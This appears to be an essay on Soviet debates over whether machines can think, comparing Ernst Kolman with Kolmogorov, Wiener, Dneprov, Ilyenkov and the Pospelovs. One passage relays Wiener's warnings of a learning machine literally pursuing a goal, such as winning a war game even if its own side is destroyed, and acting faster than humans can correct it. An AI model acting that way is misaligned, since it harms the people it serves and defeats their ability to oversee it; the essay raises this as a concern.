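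Kolman said that psychologists and philosophers had defined thought long ago, for example as "an indirect, abstract and generalized reflection of objective reality". This definition does not obviously exclude machines. Tondl considered such definitions only a first approximation, because they do not explain what reflection is. Kolman's other example, thought as a higher product of the brain, excludes machines only by assuming that they cannot think.

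Kolman's treatment of life is odder. He accepted that Engels's definition was now too narrow and said that scientists should define life by functions such as growth, self-reproduction and the exchange of matter and energy with the environment. He expected engineers to build devices that modelled these functions, possibly quite soon, yet he denied that the devices would be alive. Perhaps he meant that a model of growth is not real growth, just as a model of a storm is not wet. That would be a good reason to deny that a device was alive if it only calculated how something grows, but not if the device itself grew.

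Kolman then considered machines built from protein or living cells. He did not rule them out, though he thought they were still a dream. He argued that they would work "on a living basis" and so differ fundamentally from existing computers, which were the machines to which some people ascribed life and thought. This is a sound reply to those people, but Kolmogorov was not one of them. He had said that creating highly organised living beings was beyond the technology of the day.

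If any device that thinks no longer counts as a machine, no future invention can refute the claim that machines do not think. Kolmogorov had complained in his lecture that it was hardly intelligent to avoid an interesting question by restricting a term in this way. Kolman partly agreed, writing that only narrow-minded enemies of cybernetics would define machines as unable to reproduce themselves. Tondl saw no reason to confine technology to physical devices and mentioned early work on chemical computers.

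### Physical actions and human ideas

Kolman's most interesting argument concerns meaning. He wrote that automata would always be derivatives of man and would perform only physical actions, which have no meaning until a human being interprets them in ideas. On this view, a calculator that displays "12" produces only a pattern of lights, which a person reads as the number twelve.

This argument is convincing for a calculator, but less so for a machine that acts on its surroundings. In 1962 the "Kiev" computer, at the Ukrainian Academy's computing centre, controlled the pouring of steel in a factory hundreds of kilometres away, a job that experienced workers did by judging the flames and sparks by eye. Ware and Holland's survey describes the workers watching in bewilderment. The steel flowed at the right moment whether or not anybody interpreted the computer's signals. Kolman could still reply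 that the moment was right only for the purposes of the people who wanted steel.

A materialist faces a further difficulty, because the processes in a brain are physical too. They cannot all depend on an outside interpreter for their meaning, since that interpreter's brain would need another interpreter. Their meaning must therefore come from something about the brain's own activity and its place in the world. Kolman would presumably have named labour and social life, but he did not explain why an artificial system could never take part in them.

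Kolman also made a concession that is hard to reconcile with "always". He said that people could not formally describe a tremendous range of brain functions or transfer them to machines, but he allowed the assumption that this limit was temporary. On that assumption, scientists might one day describe sensation, emotion, will and character formally, and then nothing in principle would prevent cybernetic devices from reproducing them. Kolman could hardly imagine how to do this, but he asked only that people treat the assumption as a hypothesis.

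If the hypothesis is legitimate, Kolman could not also know that automata will always perform only physical actions. Reading "reproduce" as "imitate from outside" would make his position consistent, because a device could then show every sign of will and emotion without having either. But on that reading, formal description was never the real obstacle, and even complete success would not have changed his mind. The more natural reading is that he was less certain than he sounded.

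### One doctrine, opposite answers

Kolman presented his view as a consequence of dialectical materialism, but other Soviet writers had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, first published in Russian in 1960, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) replied to the philosopher M. N. Andryushchenko, who had denied that machines could think. They argued that the idea of a thinking machine was not idealist, because the machine is a material object and its thought would not exist apart from matter. They also denied that the idea was mechanistic. A scientist who created life from chemicals, they argued, would not be reducing life to chemistry, since greater complexity would have produced a new quality. They asked why greater complexity in automata could not likewise produce a quality analogous to thinking.

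They anticipated the objection that consciousness on Earth has arisen only in living things, and answered that treating this as a universal rule was the kind of "geocentricity" that Engels had criticised. They also sketched a machine that would choose its own goals. It would take in information through artificial sense organs, draw up several plans of action and select the best by a general criterion, such as preserving its own structure. But a person would have supplied that criterion, so the sketch does not fully answer Kolman's objection about purposes.

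Andryushchenko's answer was in some ways better than Kolman's. Andryushchenko argued that not every increase in quantity produces a new quality, and that an engineer who adds valves may only get a bigger physical device. An organism has needs because it must constantly exchange matter with its surroundings or it dies and decays, whereas a computer keeps best when nobody uses it. A toy that learns to go round an obstacle gains nothing by doing so, and its designer could just as well have made it hit the obstacle repeatedly.

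This argument gives a reason to think that a machine's goals are not its own, whereas Kolman mostly relied on the fact that somebody had built the machine. But it shows only that the machines of 1960 lacked needs. Andryushchenko did not explain why abstract thought should require a need to exchange matter, beyond the fact that thought had developed in creatures with that need. Andryushchenko also accepted that a machine with a quality *analogous* to consciousness would not contradict dialectical materialism. The disagreement was over whether to call that quality thinking, and dialectical materialism could not settle it.

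Kolman, Berg and the science writer Viktor Pekelis took up the question again in their foreword to the 1968 collection. They were more careful than Berg had been with his "never" of 1962, writing that nobody could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible, and that cybernetics could not settle the matter without philosophy. They recalled that a French physiologist, Kossa, had declared in 1955 that a machine could not learn or pass from the concrete to the abstract, and remarked that most of his assertions were already groundless. They did not consider that their own predictions might fail in the same way. They added that if a future science created artificial organisms with mental life, there would hardly be any reason to call them machines, which repeats Kolman's argument about living cells.

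Their claim that intelligence has no meaning outside society is the most original part of the foreword. They argue that people produce language and other systems of signs because they need to exchange information, and that thought develops through this exchange and through work. This is a plausible account of how human intelligence arose. Used as a definition, it excludes a computer that does sums in isolation, but it also seems to exclude a solitary alien, however clever.

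Kolman's argument does not clearly exclude the being that Kolmogorov had in mind. Kolmogorov's example of thinking was a discussion of science or literature, which is a social activity. A machine that contributed to such discussions and learned from them would have at least some place in society. Kolman would have called it an instrument of the people talking to it. To justify that, he needed a way to tell an instrument from a participant, and neither the foreword nor his reply contains one.

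## Kolman compared with Wiener and with later Soviet writers on artificial intelligence

Kolman wanted to draw a firm line between instruments and thinking beings, but Norbert Wiener doubted that the word "thinking" was precise enough for that. In September 1951, Wiener told the French magazine *Les Atomes* that whether a machine thinks is only a question of definition. Kolman quoted the remark in 1955, said that Wiener had made the same point in his first book, and equated it with the pragmatist slogan that what is true is what is useful. This was a serious charge in the Soviet Union, because under Lenin's theory of reflection a statement is true when it matches the world, regardless of who benefits from it.

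### Wiener on definitions

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, set out the reasoning behind such remarks, though he applied it to life instead of thought. People learned to use the word "life" for familiar things that seemed to belong together. When they meet something with only some of the usual features, they cannot tell from the old usage what to call it. Viruses had already raised this problem, since they persist and multiply but do not do everything that other organisms do, and machines now raised it again. Wiener therefore called the question of whether a machine is alive "semantic" and said that we may answer it "as best suits our convenience".

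Kolman's label of pragmatism is mostly unfair to Wiener. Wiener's phrase does sound like pragmatism, but he was talking about the choice of a word. Once people have agreed on what "alive" means, their convenience no longer decides whether a machine qualifies. If the agreed meaning requires growth, for example, a machine that doesn't grow is not alive.

Wiener also knew that a definition can be too wide. Disorder in a closed system tends to increase, but organisms and some machines temporarily create order around themselves. He considered calling everything that does this "alive" but noticed that the word would then cover many astronomical phenomena that hardly resemble life. Kolman made the same objection in 1968 with his example of four-legged dogs and chairs. Wiener avoided the word, whereas Kolman insisted that definitions must correspond to reality, so the question about machines has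 a right answer. Kolman's approach works well for gold because chemists found what all samples of it have in common. It would work for thought if psychologists had made a similar discovery, but the definitions he quoted fall well short of that.

Kolman's second complaint was that Wiener reduced mental and social processes to physics. As evidence, he cited a definition that he attributed to Wiener's second book, in which cybernetics is the study of "isomorphism", or sameness of structure, in the communications of mechanisms, organisms and societies. But two things can share a structure and differ in everything else. Kolman's own definition, a few lines later, also describes processes that differ in essence and agree in form. Wiener wrote that he did not "for a moment" mean that the processes of life were the same as those of machines that imitate it. Kolman may have exaggerated his differences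 with Wiener to make cybernetics safer to adopt. He assured his readers that neither Wiener's politics nor his philosophy should decide their view of it.

### Purposes, copies and vague ideas

Kolman and Wiener disagreed more deeply about purposes. Kolman held that even a self-improving machine owes its powers to a designer's plan. Wiener held a different view, which he took from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby had imagined a machine with a fairly random structure. Some of its states are close to equilibrium and last a long time, while others soon pass. A later observer will usually find the machine in one of the lasting states, and it will seem to have been seeking them, although nobody gave it that aim. Wiener compared this with Darwin's natural selection and called Ashby's idea one of the great philosophical contributions of the day.

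Ashby's idea is a good reply to the claim that purposes must come from a designer. It also supports Kolmogorov, who had asked who set the purposes of living things. But it relies on a very weak sense of "purpose", since a marble in a bowl also ends up in a lasting state, and we don't think the marble wants to be at the bottom.

Wiener was also bolder about reproduction. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he described how one machine could copy the behaviour of another whose inner workings were unknown. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine, the "black box", and into a set of standard devices. For each device, a circuit multiplies its output by the black box's and averages the product over time. The average determines how much that device must contribute to the copy. The averages can set these contributions automatically, and the combined devices then respond to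 signals much as the black box does.

Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that the copying of machines had nothing to do with biological reproduction. He agreed that the details were different, but answered that rejecting an analogy without proof is as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence. Kolman had defended analogies similarly when he accused their opponents of vitalism. But Wiener was willing to consider that animal reproduction and the copying of machines belonged to "the same order of phenomena". Kolman could not go so far, because he believed that the step from non-living to living matter brought a change in kind.

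Wiener made modest claims for existing computers. He estimated that a machine with powers comparable to a brain's would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper. He thought the brain's main advantage was its ability to work with vague ideas, such as those in poems and novels, which a computer would have to reject as formless. He advised giving people and computers the work that suits each. Kolman could have accepted all of this, but he usually wrote as if the limit were permanent, while Wiener was careful to say "at least the mechanical computers of the present day".

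### The golem and capitalism

In his 1968 essay for Berg and colleagues, Kolman retold a story from Wiener's lectures. Rabbi Löw of Prague made a golem, a clay slave, to chop wood and carry water. He brought it to life by putting a note with the name of God in its mouth. One day he forgot to remove the note when he went out. The golem chopped up his furniture, flooded his rooms and threatened the whole region until the rabbi destroyed it.

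As Kolman quotes him, Wiener added that cybernetic devices could build improved versions of themselves, and that the most complex ones break down easily. The workers who look after them must therefore be much better educated than assembly-line workers, and educated people are less willing to submit to someone else's will. Society might fall apart even if the machines did not revolt.

Kolman replied that Wiener was no Marxist and had failed to see that capitalism was to blame. Under communism, he argued, people would consciously accept collective discipline, and the will of the collective would become their own. If true, this answers the worry about rebellious workers. But the golem was not exploited or rebelling when it kept doing its task after its master had stopped paying attention, so the argument does not apply to it.

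Wiener feared the golem's kind of failure most in *God and Golem, Inc.* He illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200. Their son dies in a factory accident, and his employer sends them £200. Such magic grants what people ask for, whatever they intended, and Wiener expected machines that learn to do the same. A machine that learns to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side is wiped out, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition of victory.

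People usually avoid such disasters because they can check intermediate results and change course. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. He added in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a handle may not be enough, because machines can carry out a task faster than people can understand how they do it, so human criticism may come long after it could have helped.

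None of this depends on who owns the machine. A computer told to cut the cost of shoes could make them all in one size under a five-year plan as easily as for private profit. Wiener made the same point about the people he called "gadget worshipers", who prefer machines to unreliable human subordinates and like to leave dangerous decisions to a device that nobody can blame. He knew them best from free enterprise, but he expected to find them under communism too.

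Kolman was right that social arrangements matter, and Wiener agreed with him about much of this. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener warned against the selfish exploitation of the new machines and attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. In 1955 Kolman accused capitalists of using cybernetics to frighten educated employees with unemployment. By 1963 Wiener was calling unemployment from automation a vital difficulty of modern society.

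Kolman's plan for a communist society also contains some of the protection that Wiener wanted. He imagined a cybernetic model in which information flows equally well from the "brain" to the "peripheral organs" and back, and in which the parts adjust to local conditions instead of following a rigid program. This would help people notice mistakes. But the model also has a goal, to give everyone the greatest use of goods at the lowest cost, and Kolman did not ask what would happen if a machine pursued this goal literally.

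Kolman wrote that Wiener had told him "in the fall of 1964", at a congress on cybernetic medicine in Naples, how much he dreaded that cybernetics would be used to destroy humanity. The date is impossible, because Wiener died in March 1964. Kolman may have misremembered the year of a real conversation, or a printer or translator may have introduced the error. The mistake does not affect the comparison much, because the fears fit Wiener's books. But it is a reason to be cautious about the long quotation from the lectures, for which Kolman gives no source.

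### Dneprov's stadium

Later Soviet writers mostly shared Kolman's conclusion about thinking machines, but often for other reasons. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, describes an early example, the short story "The Game", which the engineer and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov published in 1961. In the story, 1,400 people at a congress of young mathematicians gather in a stadium and pass zeros and ones to one another according to fixed rules. After a few hours the organiser tells them that they have unknowingly translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. He concludes that a computer, whose parts cannot think at all, certainly does not think.

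The story closely anticipates the "Chinese room", which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions in Chinese symbols by following written rules. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor his replies. Searle, like Dneprov, concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

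Both arguments face the objection that the whole system might understand even if its parts don't. The objection is especially strong against Dneprov, since a translator can know Portuguese even though no single nerve cell in the translator's brain does. Searle anticipated the objection and replied that the man could learn all the rules by heart and do the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply doesn't work for Dneprov's story, because each of the mathematicians sees only a fragment.

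Dneprov's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the dialectical principle that quantity passes into quality, which Kolmogorov applied to automata in the same year. Kolman's claim that a machine's actions have no meaning until someone interprets them is easier to defend, because it does not depend on what the individual parts know. Applied to Dneprov's stadium, it would mean that the zeros and ones became a translation only when somebody read them as Russian.

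### Thought as a social activity

The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov made a more ambitious case in a 1966 essay with Aleksandr Arsen'ev and Vasily Davydov. They argued that Western cyberneticians had misunderstood the problem of man and machine by comparing a single brain with a single computer. For Ilyenkov, intelligence comes from the material and social activity of many generations, and machines are part of what mediates between one person and another. Kirtchik notes that a related idea was already dominant in Soviet psychology, where Lev Vygotsky had explained a child's mental development as essentially social.

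The foreword that Kolman signed in 1968 also tied intelligence to society, but his own essay combined this idea with arguments about living cells and the long history of evolution. Ilyenkov did not rely on either of those arguments. If he was right, even a perfect artificial copy of a brain would not think until it had grown up among people and learned to use their tools and language. His view is stricter than Kolman's about what a brain can do alone, but it gives less reason to exclude a mind made of transistors, because such a mind would have to take part in human activity but its material might not matter.

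In 1968 Ilyenkov added a literary parody, "The Mystery of the Black Box". It attacked the computer's two-valued logic as incompatible with dialectical thought, because that logic allows no contradictions and dialectical thought advances through them. Kolman had noted the limits of formal logic in 1955 but had not used them as an argument against the machine. He was wise not to, because a computer's circuits must obey consistent rules, but the sentences it stores need not agree with one another. A computer can store two opposed theories of light and compare their predictions without any contradiction in its circuits.

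Kolman had used the dependence of thought on society mainly to show what machines lacked. Yury Lotman, the leading figure of the Tartu–Moscow school of semiotics, the study of signs, also saw it as a starting point for a theory of artificial intelligence. His article "Brain – Text – Culture – Artificial Intelligence", which Kirtchik dates to 1977, proposed that such a theory should begin with culture, the collective consciousness of a society, instead of with an individual mind. Lotman and scholars like him freely borrowed the vocabulary of cybernetics.

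### The two Pospelovs

By the 1970s some Soviet scientists were building what they called artificial intelligence, and two unrelated men named Pospelov led the field. Dmitry Pospelov, a mathematician and computer scientist, was its intellectual leader. He worked on "situational management", the control of systems, such as large enterprises, that equations cannot fully describe. He told the *Literary Gazette* in 1976 that no program could yet imitate natural intelligence, and that natural intelligence was more than logic or calculation.

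His colleagues often placed chess programs outside their field, in operations research. They did so even with Kaissa, the Soviet program that had become world champion among computers, because it searched through combinations of moves without imitating a human player. The former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik came closer to their ideal. He tried to build a program, Pioneer, from a study of how a master thinks, but it never became a competitive player. On this view, a machine had to resemble human thinking in its method as well as its results even to count as an *imitation* of thought. This is almost the reverse of Kolmogorov's functional definition, and it demands more than Kolman required of a scientific analogy.

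Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general, did most of the political work for Soviet artificial intelligence. In 1986, Kirtchik recounts, he asked the Academy of Sciences to set up a council on the subject, while telling it that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would. He put the number of Soviet specialists at 250, when the United States probably had several thousand. The Academy set up the council in 1987.

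He had explained his view in a 1985 book with Valery Irikov and Andrey Kurilov. Computers can produce the same results as human creative work, he wrote, because people have put their knowledge into them in material form, but the machine has no intellect of its own. On this view, a chess tournament between computers is really one between their programmers. This is very close to the position of Kolman, who had quoted Marx on machines as organs of the human brain. It also has the same weakness as Kolman's argument from design, since a program can outplay its programmer. By this account Kaissa would count as artificial intelligence, so the field's leaders did not fully agree on what the term covered.

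### How far the agreement went

All these writers treated the computer as a tool and distinguished the imitation of thought from thought itself. Kirtchik argues that this was a genuine consensus, which cyberneticians and engineers helped philosophers build. She doubts that the campaign against cybernetics in the early 1950s can explain it, because the field's supporters reached the same conclusion as its critics. Slava Gerovitch looked for an explanation in national culture, contrasting an American idea of freedom as choice with a Russian regard for creativity. Kirtchik finds this misleading because, in her view, Soviet writers praised creativity to oppose mechanical accounts of the mind, and freedom of choice had little to do with it.

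She identifies two arguments that Soviet authors made repeatedly. The first was that computers calculate but cannot create, so they can only rearrange existing patterns. The second was that human thinking is social in origin. Kolman's view is closer to the second. He allowed that programmed machines could form scientific hypotheses, which many of his contemporaries would not have granted.

Kirtchik's thesis is convincing for the people who ran Soviet artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s. It is weaker for the early 1960s, when Sobolev, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in all defended the idea that machines could think. She quotes Kolmogorov as a "big sceptic" in practice who nevertheless refused to hide behind the claim that there is no dialectic in a machine. He agreed with other sceptics about the computers of his day but not about what was possible, which he and Kolman had quarrelled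 over.

The later agreement also partly reflected who belonged to the field. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who became internationally known for their mathematical theory of learning from examples, were not members of the Academy's bodies on artificial intelligence. Neither was Mark Aizerman's rival group on machine learning. The consensus therefore represents one part of Soviet research better than the whole, though their absence doesn't show that they believed machines could think.

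There is no evidence that Kolman changed his mind about machines after he left for Sweden in 1976. He did publicly break with the Communist Party, ending 58 years of membership in an open letter to Leonid Brezhnev that September. He could still hold most of his arguments against thinking machines, because they rest on claims about matter, design and meaning that do not require loyalty to the Soviet state. His answer to Wiener was harder to keep, because it assumed that people in a communist society would willingly make the will of the collective their own, and by 1976 Kolman was no longer willing to do so himself.
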